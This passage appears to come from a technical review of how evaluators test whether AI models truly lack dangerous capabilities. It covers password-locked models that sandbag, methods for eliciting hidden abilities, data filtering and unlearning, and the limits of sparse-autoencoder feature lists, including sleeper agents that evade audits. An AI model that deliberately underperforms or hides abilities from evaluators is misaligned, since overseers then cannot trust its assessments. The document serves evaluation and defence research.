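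Le and colleagues tested eleven password-locked models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, with 1.5 to 32 billion weights. On grade-school science questions, grafting recovered between 94 and 101 percent of the gap between locked and unlocked accuracy. Fine-tuning recovered 90 to 103 percent, while adding random noise to the weights recovered at most 3 percent. On models that Hofstätter and colleagues had released, grafting recovered 99 and 94 percent of the gap in two versions of Mistral-7B, but only 44 percent in Gemma-2-9B.

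The evidence on code is less complete. Grafting recovered at least 92 percent of the gap in three models specialised for programming but only 39 percent in a general one, and Le and colleagues had built all four models themselves. They therefore say they have overturned the earlier conclusion for multiple-choice questions but only narrowed it for code.

Grafting also requires activations recorded with the password switched on, which a real evaluator may not have. The researchers used these to find v and t\*. Two to five pairs of honest and sandbagging examples were enough, and examples from harmless science questions unlocked about 90 percent of the withheld performance on questions about hazardous knowledge. But the models were sandbagging on the harmless questions too. A model that held back only on biology would provide no contrast between honest and sandbagging answers on grade-school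 science. Using a reference obtained without any password, Le and colleagues recovered only about 28 percent. A direction taken from a model prompted to sandbag recovered almost nothing from a model fine-tuned to sandbag.

### The best method varies from model to model

In *Eliciting Sandbagged LLM Capability via Structural Interventions on Attention-Head Functional Networks* (November 2026), Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues studied attention heads, the units within each layer that move information between positions in the text. They measured which heads varied together over 400 questions, sorted them into groups, and compared the groups when the model was told to answer correctly and when it was told to underperform. In all four models they tested, heads had fewer strong links to their own group when the model was told to underperform.

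They then switched off the heads that had lost the most links. This raised the MMLU score of a sandbagging Mistral model with 24 billion weights from 24 to 53 percent, while switching off the same number of randomly chosen heads left it at 22 percent. When the four models were answering honestly, switching off the selected heads lowered their accuracy by at most 1.25 percentage points. In a stronger version of the method, they used four correct demonstrations to train small adjustments to the selected heads. The table gives MMLU accuracy in percent. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that trains only a small set of added weights.

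| Model | While sandbagging | Five worked examples in the prompt | LoRA fine-tuning | Trained adjustments to selected heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 47 | 51 | 60 | 64 |
| Mistral-24B | 24 | 16 | 65 | 71 |
| Qwen3-32B | 27 | 73 | 57 | 70 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 17 | 20 | 74 | 77 |

Giving the model five worked examples was the most effective of these methods on Qwen3-32B, but it made Mistral-24B perform worse. An evaluator who had learned from Qwen that a few examples are enough to reveal a hidden capability would have wrongly concluded that Mistral lacked one.

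Repeated runs of the same method can also differ widely. When Niyigaba and colleagues fully fine-tuned Qwen3-32B five times and tested it on a set of science questions, the average score was 77 percent and the standard deviation was 32 points. At least one of those runs must have scored far below the average, and an evaluator who did only that run would have missed most of the ability.

Fine-tuning has been the standard recommendation for revealing hidden capabilities since 2024, but the two 2026 studies also differ in how well it worked. It recovered nearly all the hidden ability in the eleven models that Le and colleagues locked. Niyigaba and colleagues tested two locked Mistral models built by Hofstätter and colleagues. Full fine-tuning reached only 28 percent accuracy on one and 18 percent on the other, while five worked examples in the prompt reached 58 and 51 percent. Differences in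 the locks, the number of demonstrations or the training settings could each explain the discrepancy, and neither study separates these factors.

Some password locks resist nearly every attempt to recover the hidden capability. Le and colleagues took a password-locked model and added circuit breaking, a training method that scrambles a model's internal processing of chosen inputs, in this case any input without the password. Grafting then made the model slightly worse, and no other method they tried, including fine-tuning, recovered more than 19 percent of the gap. With the password, the model still came within four percentage points of its original accuracy. An evaluator without the password would have seen these methods fail even though the model still had the ability.

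When an elicitation method fails to find a capability, the method may simply be weak. Evaluators can test this by password-locking a copy of the model and having colleagues who don't know the password try the method on it. If the method unlocks all eleven of eleven such control models, its true detection rate is above 76 percent with 95 percent confidence, provided the controls are independent and resemble the model under test. Natural sandbagging may not resemble a password lock, and no statistical correction can account for that difference.

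### Recovered or taught?

Successful fine-tuning can be ambiguous too. Suppose that fine-tuning on 200 expert plans raises the share of the laboratory planner's plans that would work from 3 to 45 percent. The model may already have had the ability to plan, or it may have learned it from the expert plans. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, note that a latent ability and an absent one can look identical before training, and that scores can improve with more data in both cases. The type of training isn't enough to distinguish them either. According to *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026), a model can learn behaviour from good demonstrations that it would never have produced otherwise, while reinforcement learning may only amplify what it could already do.

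Whether a capability is hidden or absent determines whether a claim about what the weights contain now is true. It hardly matters for a claim that an attacker can't get the capability within a stated budget, such as $5,000. If that much fine-tuning gives an attacker a working planner, the claim is false whether the fine-tuning uncovered the capability or created it.

If a model can do a task after long fine-tuning, that is weak evidence that it had the ability before, because the training may have taught it. Suppose a short fine-tuning run succeeds on 90 percent of models that hide an ability and 10 percent of models that lack it. A success then multiplies the odds that the ability was hidden by nine. If a much longer run succeeds on 99 percent of models that hide the ability and 90 percent of those that lack it, a success multiplies the odds by only 1.1. These figures are invented, but any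 training run long enough to teach the task will have the same problem.

The amount of data is the simplest clue. One worked solution can't contain a course in programming, so when one demonstration restores a model's performance on thousands of varied problems, most of the skill must already have been there. Donoway and colleagues make the idea precise by counting bits. Let ℓᵢ be the model's loss on example i just before it trains on that example, measured as −log₂ of the probability it gives to the correct answer. Let L be the trained model's average loss on new examples. The excess description length is

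EDL = (ℓ₁ − L) + (ℓ₂ − L) + … + (ℓₙ − L),

which measures how much generally useful information the model has absorbed from the training data.

A model that guesses blindly among four answers has a loss of 2 bits. Suppose its loss drops to 0.1 after only five examples of a 1,000-example run and stays there. The total excess loss above 0.1 is then 5 × 1.9 = 9.5 bits, enough to pick one option out of about 700 but far too little to convey the answers to hundreds of unrelated questions. If the loss instead falls steadily over all 1,000 examples, the total is about 950 bits, which looks much more like teaching.

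A low total suggests that the model already had the capability, but doesn't prove it. Donoway and colleagues show that a single example can teach a model a great deal if the underlying rule is simple, so learning something new can also produce a low total. A model may also improve quickly at first just because it has learned the format of the answers. The total depends on the training algorithm too, so evaluators can compare two models fairly only if they train both in the same way.

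Another check is to test the model on tasks left out of the training data. Greenblatt and colleagues fine-tuned locked models on one area of mathematics and found that performance in the other areas recovered equally well. In models locked on both programming and mathematics, demonstrations of one also unlocked the other. Training on programming would not normally teach a model that much mathematics, so it more likely recovered a hidden ability than learned a new one. Grafting provides stronger evidence, because an edit calculated from grade-school science questions contains no virology. If a model answers virology questions correctly after such an edit, the knowledge must already have been in the model.

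Transfer can fail even when an ability is present. Greenblatt and colleagues did not efficiently unlock the model by fine-tuning it on a subject that the lock had never covered. Newly learned skills also transfer to some extent. The laboratory planner is especially hard to judge by transfer, because 200 expert plans could teach general habits, such as checking the equipment list, that help with procedures that aren't in the plans.

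The most direct control is a second model known to lack the ability. Evaluators would give both models the same fine-tuning and compare their gains. Suppose the planner improves by 42 percentage points. If a matched model that was not trained on laboratory procedures improves by only 5, most of the planner's gain probably came from something it already had. If the matched model improves by 38, the planner probably learned most of it from the fine-tuning. It is hard to make a model that lacks the ability but is otherwise the same.

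### Removing knowledge after training, or never supplying it

Unlearning methods try to remove knowledge from a finished model, but so far they have mostly hidden it. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues review earlier attempts and report that at most a few hundred steps of fine-tuning can consistently undo them. They also applied circuit breaking to models with some knowledge relevant to biological weapons, and the protection quickly wore off when they fine-tuned the models on Wikipedia text. Since that text was not about biological weapons, the models had evidently kept the knowledge.

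The main experiment in *Deep Ignorance* kept the knowledge out of the training data. The researchers trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words). They first compiled a list of terms from 24,453 scientific documents related to biological threats. The strictest filter removed every training document that contained at least two of these terms, about 8 percent of the main collection. A less strict version sent some flagged documents to a classifier, which restored the harmless ones. Filtering added less than 1 percent to the total computation.

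To measure what the models had learned, O'Brien and colleagues used a multiple-choice test of knowledge that is related to biological threats but harmless in itself. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46 percent on the original test, so they removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone. In another version, they did not show the model the options together, but compared the probability it assigned to each. The filtered models scored about as well as chance on that version, and their general abilities did not appear to decline.

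The filtered models also withstood 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of text about the missing subject, more than ten times what models protected by later training had resisted. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia text left their knowledge of the subject unchanged. One would expect these results from models that had never learned the material, so evaluators can use filtered models for comparison. If another model's score rises sharply after a few dozen steps while a filtered model's barely moves, the other model almost certainly had a hidden capability.

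The attack still took only about 17 hours on two graphics processors, which costs far less than the $100,000 of computing in the laboratory planner's budget. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps isn't many and that anyone able to run 100 could probably run thousands. They think good training data may be the real obstacle, since the test and the documents behind it reportedly cost more than $200,000 to make. They also note that stronger attacks probably exist.

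Models trained on filtered data could still use the missing information when someone supplied it. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions based on abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered well when the prompt included the relevant abstract. Circuit breaking did block this, so the two defences complement each other, but no model withstood fine-tuning and supplied text together. Filtering can therefore support a claim that a model lacks a capability when working from memory, but not when it has a search engine, unless the information is also hard to find.

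A higher score after fine-tuning may not mean that a model has recovered hidden knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned filtered models on documents containing deliberately false biology, hoping to make the models more resistant. The models' scores often rose, even though false statements can't teach correct facts and the models had little knowledge to recover. The researchers suspect that the documents made the models familiar enough with biological language to exploit weaknesses in the test.

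These models were all small by current standards, answered multiple-choice questions, and had no training as assistants. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works for precise knowledge found in a small share of documents, but not for tendencies such as rudeness, which a model can learn from almost any part of its training data. Skills that combine many ordinary abilities may be just as hard to filter out.

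### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Hacking appears to be a skill of that kind. In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model with about three trillion weights, and planned to let anyone download it. According to *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026), the company removed cyber-related data from the training text and the simulated reinforcement learning tasks, but kept general coding skills.

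Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports the results of Moonshot's in-house test, in which models try to exploit real software flaws. The previous model, Kimi K3, solved 33.3 percent of the tasks. A version of the new model trained with the data that Moonshot later cut solved 90.5 percent, and the released version, trained without that data, solved 81 percent. Removing the data therefore lowered the new model's score by 9.5 points, which left about five sixths of its 57.2-point gain over Kimi K3.

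The most likely reason is that finding and exploiting a flaw depends heavily on reading code, running programs and persisting through many steps, all of which Moonshot wanted to keep. The timing of the cuts may also have limited their effect. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a version of Kimi K3 with much more training on top, and cuts to that added training could not remove anything K3 had already learned.

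Moonshot's stated aim was to avoid publishing weights that would extend "the absolute frontier of cyber capability", and it did not claim that the model couldn't hack. The released model is still very capable. In *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute reports testing it on three cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model attacks over many steps. It performed about as well as Anthropic's Mythos 5, although neither completed the hardest range. Because the weights are public, users can also fine-tune the model on the kind of material Moonshot left out, so 81 percent is closer to a lower bound than an upper bound.

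Kimi would make a poor matched control for a study of hacking, since a model that still solves four out of five tasks hardly lacks the ability. It also shows that a description of the training data establishes little about what a model can do, because a developer could truthfully say "We removed the hacking data" about a model that hacks well.

### Absence up to a budget

If evaluators try hard to bring out the ability and fail, they have evidence for the third of the four increasingly strong claims, that nobody could bring it out within a stated budget. In a good report on the laboratory planner, evaluators might write that they fine-tuned it on up to 500 expert plans, repeated each run five times, tried reinforcement learning and activation edits, and gave it search tools. They might also report that its success rate stayed below 2 percent in every case, at 95 percent confidence, and that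 the same methods recovered at least 90 percent of the hidden ability in locked copies of the model. These results would be strong evidence that attackers with similar data, money and skill couldn't bring the ability out either.

Most of those details are included because the experiments showed what happens without them. A report that omits the quality of the demonstrations could conceal the problem Greenblatt and colleagues found with Llama 7B's answers, and a single training run could fail by chance. If the evaluators never put reference material in the prompt, they have tested the model's memory, not what it can do with a textbook. They also need to record what the best method achieved, because an average over several methods would understate the result of the one that worked.

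Extending the result from the methods tried to every method within the budget is harder. Evaluators might extrapolate from a plot of success rate against the amount of training, but a flat line may not stay flat. With the gate that Le and colleagues found, accuracy in the locked models barely moved until the edit crossed a threshold, then rose sharply. Safety margins like those Buhl and colleagues propose would help, but nobody yet knows how large they should be for hidden abilities.

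The claim also needs a date, because methods for unlocking hidden capabilities improve. Someone who used only the steering methods of 2025 could have truthfully reported failing to unlock the Mistral models that Hofstätter and colleagues released. By August 2026, an edit fitted to only a few dozen pairs of examples recovered nearly all of the missing performance from the same weights.

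## The argument from a complete list of features

Elicitation has to start from inputs that somebody thought of. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴ possible 20-token prompts, so evaluators will never try more than a tiny fraction of them. Enumerative safety would replace this search with a review of every feature the network represents. If there are a million features, 100 reviewers could split the list and, at one minute per feature, finish in about a month.

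Researchers at Anthropic outlined the idea in 2022, in their work on superposition. In *Interpretability Dreams*, Olah (2023) explained that people who work on safety want to claim that a model will never lie or manipulate anyone, whatever the input. Machine learning normally deals with averages over some distribution of inputs. Olah thought that enumerating a complete set of features might cover all of a model's behaviour "in some sense". He called the idea vague and highly speculative, and said it would require solving both superposition and the problem of scale.

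In the 2022 outline, the researchers hoped to show that a model's deception features play no part in certain circuits, which are groups of connected features that carry out a computation together. They didn't expect to find that a model had no feature for deception, because a model that represents the world will represent bad behaviour too.

### Five premises

Applied to a dangerous capability, the argument runs as follows:

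1. The network's computation consists entirely of features and their interactions.
2. The researchers' method finds all of the features.
3. Every feature on the resulting list has a correct description.
4. If the network had the dangerous capability, a recognisable feature or combination of features on the list would reveal it.
5. No feature or combination on the list reveals it.

Therefore the network lacks the capability. This follows from the fourth and fifth premises alone, and the other three are reasons to trust the list.

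Whether computation consists entirely of features depends partly on how "feature" is defined. If a feature is anything the network computes with, the premise is true by definition, but then features need not be directions in activation space or make sense to a human. In *The strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* (2024), Lewis Smith, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, distinguishes the weak hypothesis that networks represent many things as directions from the strong hypothesis that they represent everything this way. He thinks experiments support the weak hypothesis well. Enumerative safety requires the strong hypothesis to be true and each direction to have a single meaning that people can understand. Finding more examples of understandable directions does little to establish either condition.

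*Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* points out that the features a model computes with need not form a dictionary for its activations. Suppose a layer stores each of 1,000 chemicals as a different mixture of 50 properties, such as "flammable", and later layers use both the chemicals and the properties. To reconstruct the activations for a chemical, an SAE needs one dictionary entry if it has learned the chemicals, but many if it has learned the properties. It will therefore tend to learn the chemicals, and its dictionary may have no entry for "flammable" even though the model uses that property.

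Nobody can directly check whether a method finds every feature because, as Shi and colleagues note, the true features of a trained network are usually unknown. Current dictionaries lack entries for some information the model clearly has, and they leave part of its activations unexplained. They also depend on the text used to train them. An SAE trained on a password-locked model's activations might have no feature for the hidden skill if the password never appeared in that text. The list of features was supposed to replace testing with prompts, but it would then miss the same skill that prompts without the password miss.

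It is easier to test whether descriptions are correct, at least one at a time. Researchers can check whether a description predicts when a feature is active, or edit the feature and see what changes in the output. A description can pass the first test and fail the second, since an accurately described feature may play no part in the network's computation. Shi and colleagues also cite experiments in which SAEs whose directions had barely moved from their random starting values scored nearly as well as fully trained ones on several standard evaluations. Some features may have no good description in terms of text. Smith gives the example of a counter in a loop, which makes sense only to someone who understands the procedure that uses it. Even if 99.9 percent of a million descriptions were correct, 1,000 would be wrong, and the dangerous feature's description could be among them.

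### Harmless parts

The fourth premise is the hardest to defend, because a dangerous skill may consist of harmless parts. Charbel-Raphaël Segerie (2023), in *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, considered enumerative safety "doomed from the start" mainly for this reason. He compared features to atoms, because the dangers of a molecule are hard to predict from the dangers of its individual atoms. The properties that worry people, such as the ability to hack, belong to the model as a whole. Even situational awareness, a model's knowledge of its own circumstances, probably draws on features for things like the date, the location and the user's needs. Removing these features would make the model less useful.

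The laboratory planner presents the same problem. Its list might include features for chemical reactions, sterile containers, waiting times, the order of steps and common mistakes. A model that helps students with coursework would need all of them. Whether the planner can also write a working plan for a dangerous procedure depends on how it combines these features.

Anthropic's researchers saw a simple case of such composition in Claude 3 Sonnet. They asked the model for the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball, and the features that contributed to its answer, Sacramento, included ones for Bryant, the Los Angeles Lakers and California. The researchers said they had picked a particularly clear example, but it shows that a model can answer a question by combining features for the separate steps. Someone reading the feature list would learn that the model represents Bryant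 and California, but would have to infer that it can get from one to the other.

Some skills may have no feature of their own, however complete the list. Smith borrows the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea of tacit knowledge, which a system acts on without storing it as a separate item. A chess program might move its knights correctly because of many small circuits and rules of thumb, none of which represents the rule for knights. AlphaZero, which plays chess partly by searching through possible continuations, might prefer a move because a search 200 moves deep favoured it. The reasons for that move may appear only in the behaviour of the whole system. Smith would be surprised to find a literal search of this kind in a language model's weights, but software that has a language model draft a plan, criticise it and try again can search outside the weights.

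A feature list also contains no success rates, and a claim that a model lacks a capability has to specify one. Two models could have exactly the same features, yet only one might be reliable enough at each step to complete a long plan. An auditor who had only the feature lists could not tell the two models apart.

### One pathogen feature, two models

The opposite mistake is to treat a feature that represents a dangerous subject as evidence of a dangerous ability. Segerie gives the example of a feature that seems to represent a gun. The system might be dangerous, or it might only recognise guns.

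Suppose auditors search two models for a feature that responds to descriptions of a certain pathogen. The first model screens messages for a chat service. It has the feature because it must recognise the messages it blocks, but it can't plan laboratory work. The second model is a laboratory planner, trained on text from which the developers removed everything about the pathogen. It lacks the feature, but it plans well and can read scientific papers. If a user gives it a paper about the pathogen, it may be able to apply those skills to what the paper describes. Auditors who relied on the feature alone would reject the message filter and approve the planner.

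The planner's side of this example has some experimental support, since the filtered models that O'Brien and colleagues trained could use the knowledge they lacked once someone supplied it. Segerie similarly points out that a network that can look up a recipe in a book and follow it doesn't need to contain the recipe.

Auditors can learn more by editing a feature than by reading its label. When Anthropic's researchers raised an "unsafe code" feature in Claude 3 Sonnet to five times its highest observed value, the model wrote a program with a memory error that it otherwise avoided. So the feature affected the code the model wrote, rather than only detecting bad code. But the experiment forced the model into an unusual state, and writing a short program with a memory error takes far less skill than serious hacking. The researchers also warned against reading much into the existence of such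 features. In the pathogen example, editing might show that the message filter's feature only affects which messages it blocks. Editing wouldn't help with the planner, which has no pathogen feature to edit.

### Counting the combinations

If checking single features isn't enough, auditors could check combinations. A list of n features contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs and n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 triples, so a million features form about 5 × 10¹¹ pairs and 1.7 × 10¹⁷ triples. A computer that checked a million combinations per second would take about six days to check the pairs and about 5,300 years to check the triples. A laboratory plan surely involves more than three features, and there are about 3 × 10⁵³ possible sets of ten.

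It is also unclear how to check a combination of features. Auditors can't tell from two features' labels what the network does when both are active. They could run the network on inputs that activate both, but that would be behavioural testing again.

Auditors could save work by checking only the combinations that occur in real text. If 100 features are active at each token, one token supplies 4,950 pairs and 161,700 triples. Even if no triple appeared twice, it would take about a trillion tokens to see every possible triple. Auditors who skip combinations missing from their sample have again examined only the inputs they collected, and an attacker can look for unusual inputs.

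Reading the connections between features from the weights would avoid the need to choose inputs. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) explain that this is difficult too, because the number of possible connections grows with the square of the number of features. Anthropic was training dictionaries with tens of millions of features at the time, and the researchers worried that they would eventually need billions. A billion features would have about 10¹⁸ possible connections.

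Many of these connections would be noise caused by superposition. For example, if a network represents three features as the three arrows at 120 degrees in a plane and only has to copy each feature to its output, the effective connection from feature 1 to output 2 is the inner product of their arrows, −½, although copying requires no connection between them. Olah and colleagues call such connections interference weights and think they may be the main obstacle to analysing the circuits of a whole model. Separating them exactly from the useful connections is intractable for all the weights of a large model, though approximations that need less computation looked promising in toy models.

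Olah and colleagues think alignment researchers can probably ignore interference weights, but they aren't fully convinced. Ignoring them seems riskier when the question is what an attacker could get a model to do. Interference weights affect the network's behaviour, and one hypothesis is that they help cause adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered slightly to make a network make a mistake.

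The search may be shorter if features have some higher-level organisation. Olah hoped that they would fall into families, and pointed to apparent ones such as "token X in language Y". If a million features formed 1,000 families, there would be only 499,500 pairs of families and about 166 million triples, which would make the search manageable. But a family such as "substance X in procedure Y" could contain thousands of harmless members and one dangerous one, so auditors would still have to look inside each family unless they had reason to think all its members were equally safe.

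### Segerie's partial retreat

About a year and a half after his post, Segerie reviewed it and withdrew some of his criticism. SAEs had worked better than he expected. He now saw only a 30 to 70 percent chance that he had been right about the feasibility of listing all features, and wrote that enumerative safety "could represent an endgame for interpretability". He was 70 to 90 percent confident that parts of his objection to using the list for safety still held. In particular, he still thought that nobody had properly defined what makes a feature dangerous. For example, a model might use a feature to recognise flattery but not to flatter anyone.

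He also doubted that SAEs could rule out behaviour that emerges only in new circumstances. His example was a sleeper agent, a model trained to behave well until a certain trigger appears in its input. He expected researchers to find no feature for deception if they trained an SAE only on text without the trigger. He acknowledged that the example might be unfair, because a sleeper agent's own training includes deceptive behaviour, and suggested that someone run the experiment. He also suspected that some features are spread over several layers and that others are beyond human understanding.

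Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, had objected to the original post on broader grounds. He argued that the uses of a scientific breakthrough are hard to imagine in advance, as they were with electricity, and that interpretability is the best route to a principled understanding of neural networks. This is a good reason to do the research, but it gives little help to a regulator who has to use today's tools to judge a claim that a model lacks a dangerous capability.

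### Capabilities with a bottleneck

The argument is more convincing when a capability requires one particular component. If a model doesn't have that component, it lacks the capability. Auditors only have to search thoroughly for that component, and they don't have to check what the model's other features can do together.

The best candidates are precise pieces of knowledge. Suppose a laboratory procedure works only at a certain temperature, which three papers report and nobody can work out from general chemistry. A planner that hasn't stored the temperature can't reliably write a working plan from memory, however well it orders the steps.

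A model that doesn't know the right temperature could still guess it. If there are 20 equally plausible temperatures and the rest of the plan is right, a guess will work 5 percent of the time, which is too often to support a claim that the success rate is below 2 percent. To keep the rate below 2 percent, there must be more than 50 plausible values if the user gets one attempt, and more than 5,000 if the user can try 100 different values and tell which one works. A missing fact is therefore a useful bottleneck only if it is hard to guess and hard to find by trial and error.

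It must also be hard to look up, since a planner with web access could find one of the three papers.

Most importantly, the component has to be necessary for the task. Specialists in the task can usually judge this better than people who study neural networks, but even they may overlook another procedure that works at any temperature. Researchers could test the claim by removing the component from a model that has the capability and then trying hard to restore the capability. If the model still succeeded, they would know that it had another way to do the task.

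Hacking probably has no such bottleneck, which would help explain why Kimi K3.1 Pro still hacks well despite Moonshot's data cuts. A model that has never seen a description of a software flaw may still find it by reading the code. General abilities are also of little use as bottlenecks. Planning, for example, requires keeping track of the order of steps, but any model good enough to sell will be able to do that, so auditors will never find the ability missing.

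### When a search finds nothing

Even with a true bottleneck, auditors observe only that they didn't find a component, not that it is missing. Eftekharizadeh (2026) illustrates the difference in *What Would Falsify It?*. The study added a hint to multiple-choice questions, in the form of a sentence that named a wrong answer as an expert's conclusion. In three models, the hint raised the rate of choosing that answer by 64 to 68 percentage points, but the models' explanations rarely mentioned it. Eftekharizadeh then looked for internal evidence that the models nevertheless used the hint when they wrote the explanations.

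None of the evidence from the three models passed its control, though some of the results looked successful. In one model, Eftekharizadeh found a direction that predicted the hint very accurately, and editing the activations along it had a large effect. But editing along a direction fitted to scrambled labels by the same procedure produced 61 to 76 percent of that effect. A fourth model passed one test, although the edits being compared differed in size, which makes that result hard to interpret.

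A failed control supports only the verdict "not established" for the pathway under test, so Eftekharizadeh didn't conclude that the models ignored the hint when explaining themselves. The hint could still have acted through a different part of the activations, a nonlinear code or components that nobody examined. The same limit applies to a search for dangerous knowledge, where an auditor can show that a mechanism exists with one clear example but has to rule out every form it could take to show that it doesn't.

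How much an empty search should count depends on how often the search works. Let a be the probability that a model with the capability has the component, and b the probability that a model without the capability has it anyway. Let s be the probability that the search finds the component when it is there. Ignoring false alarms, an empty search multiplies the odds that the model has the capability by

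(1 − as)/(1 − bs).

With the invented values a = 0.9, b = 0.2 and s = 0.8, this is 0.28/0.84, so an empty search divides the odds by three. Even a perfect search, with s = 1, would divide them only by eight, because one capable model in ten does the task without the component. Auditors can estimate s by running the same search on models that they know contain the component, but they can estimate a only by finding out how else a model could do the task.

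## Which concepts a feature dictionary misses

Auditors searching a dictionary can miss a dangerous component in two ways. The dictionary may have no latent for it, or the auditors may overlook the latent because its label is misleading or because it does not activate on the inputs they tried.

### Rare concepts

In 2024, Anthropic's researchers tested how well their dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet covered concepts the model knew. They gave the model a phrase such as "The physicist Richard Feynman", took the five latents most active on the last token, and had the model write a description of each. A human rater then judged whether any description was specific to the concept. Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough and name many streets in them, but the largest dictionary, with 34 million latents, had latents for only about 60 percent of the boroughs.

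Concepts that appeared more often in text were much more likely to have a latent. The researchers checked 100 to 200 concepts in each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals and foods. Frequently mentioned elements almost always had a latent, while obscure ones did not. In all three dictionaries they trained, a concept had a 50% chance of having its own latent when its frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of live latents (those that are ever active). For the largest dictionary, which had about 12 million live latents, that was slightly less than one mention per 12 million tokens.

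Suppose a dangerous laboratory technique appears once in a billion tokens. That is roughly 80 times too rare for it to have an even chance of appearing in that dictionary. By the same rule, an even chance would take about a billion live latents. If each layer of the model has 4,000 activations, each latent needs 8,000 weights, half in the encoder and half in the decoder, so the SAE would have 8 trillion weights. That is more than twice as many as Kimi K3.1 Pro has, and the SAE would cover only one layer. Extending the rule to a billion latents is a guess, because it comes from one layer of one model and from concepts that a single word can name. Still, it suggests that nobody will soon cover such techniques just by training larger dictionaries.

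A concept without its own latent can still affect the reconstruction through a combination of other latents. For example, latents for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" together identify New York City. Auditors would have to recognise a combination of individually harmless latents to find the dangerous technique this way.

Whether an SAE has a latent for a technique depends as much on its training text as on its size. If a technique appears once per billion tokens of ordinary text, there is about a 61 percent chance that a 500-million-token sample doesn't contain it. An SAE that needed 1,000 examples to learn a latent would have to train on a trillion tokens of that text, but on only 100 million tokens of text where the technique appears once per 100,000. If the developers removed dangerous documents from the SAE's training text, the SAE might have no latent for the technique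 at any size, even if the model had learned the technique earlier. Anthropic's researchers couldn't tell whether frequency in the model's training data or in the SAE's mattered, because the two were very similar.

### Training an SAE on the suspect subject

To enrich the training text for a subject, Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024), in *Decoding Dark Matter*, started with a small set of examples, retrieved similar passages from a large collection, and fine-tuned a general SAE on those passages. For physics, they used 9,200 tokens of examples to retrieve 13.9 million tokens of web text. The resulting SAE had latents for a much larger share of rare physics words than the same general SAE fine-tuned on the whole collection.

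They also changed what the SAE minimises. Ordinary training minimises the average loss, so it can neglect a few rare passages. The tilted loss gives more weight to the worst cases:

(1/t) × ln[ (e^(tL₁) + … + e^(tL_N)) / N ],

where Lᵢ is the loss on example i and a larger t puts more weight on large losses. If 99 examples have a loss of 1 and one has a loss of 5, the average is 1.04, but the tilted loss with t = 2 is about 2.7. The SAE therefore gains much more from learning to reconstruct the neglected example. Muhamed and colleagues found that this improved the detection of rare concepts, but gave less precise control over individual ones.

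In another experiment, Muhamed and colleagues used specialised SAEs to remove gender information from a small model that classified biographies by profession. The model's training data contained only male professors and female nurses, so it could classify every training example correctly by relying on gender. They report that the method, starting from five example biographies, increased accuracy by 12.5 percent on the group the model classified least accurately.

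Specialised SAEs look like the best available way to capture rare concepts when auditors have a particular danger in mind. However, they require examples of the danger and a collection of text that contains more of them. An auditor who already has good examples could also train a probe. Specialised SAEs may still turn up related concepts that nobody named, but they can't support a claim that the whole network is free of dangerous features, because someone has to choose which subjects they cover.

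### Splitting and absorption

A dictionary may cover a concept without having a single latent that corresponds to it. The smallest of the Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries, with a million latents, had one latent for San Francisco. The 4-million-latent dictionary had two, and the largest had eleven. Researchers call this feature splitting. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) gives a simpler example from a dictionary for Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model. One latent responds to words starting with a lowercase "l" and another to words starting with a capital "L".

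Auditors can manage splitting if they know about it. Suppose the laboratory planner's dictionary has separate latents for growing viruses in eggs, in cell cultures and in animals. If the auditors switch off only the first, the planner may still write good plans using the other two, and the auditors could wrongly conclude that its plans barely depend on latents about growing viruses. To detect splits, Chanin and colleagues train a probe on the most useful latent, then on the best two, and so on. If an extra latent makes the probe much more accurate, the concept is probably split.

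Absorption is harder to notice. A general latent appears to track a concept but does not activate in some cases where a more specific latent does. In another Gemma dictionary, Chanin and colleagues found a latent that activated on most words starting with "S" but not on "short". A different latent, which activated on "short", carried the information about its first letter instead.

The sparsity penalty explains why, much as it favoured a combined latent for the three arrows. Let u be the direction for "starts with S" and v the direction for "short", both of length one and perpendicular to each other. Since "short" always starts with S, its activations contain u + v. An SAE can rebuild this in two ways:

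- with separate latents for u and v, at a penalty of λ + λ = 2λ;
- with one latent along (u + v)/√2, active at strength √2, at a penalty of about 1.41λ.

Both rebuild the activations perfectly, so training favours the second. The "starts with S" latent is still useful for other words but no longer needs to activate on "short". Chanin and colleagues saw the same effect in a simulation with four features. The SAE recovered all four when they occurred independently. When one feature occurred only together with another, the SAE learned a combined latent, and the general latent no longer activated when both features were present.

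To confirm that this was happening in Gemma, they switched off the latent for "short" and found that it had by far the largest effect on the model's ability to name the word's first letter. Once they had removed the part of the latent that pointed in the "starts with S" direction, switching it off had little effect. The latent was only weakly aligned with that direction, but it was active enough to make up for this.

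Absorption could hide a dangerous case from a safety search. A "growing a virus" latent might activate correctly for hundreds of ordinary viruses but not for one dangerous virus that has its own latent. Auditors who tested the general latent on ordinary examples would think it was reliable. They could still find the specific latent, but its label might give only the virus's name, even though the latent also carries information about growing it.

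Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested on a language model, including hundreds of public ones. Their measure probably understates absorption, since it counts only cases where the general latents don't activate at all and one other latent dominates. Wider and sparser SAEs had more absorption, so a larger dictionary may cover more rare concepts but have less reliable general latents. None of the latents they tested identified first letters as well as a linear probe. Auditors who can name the concept they are looking for should therefore use a probe alongside the dictionary.

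### Another seed, another list

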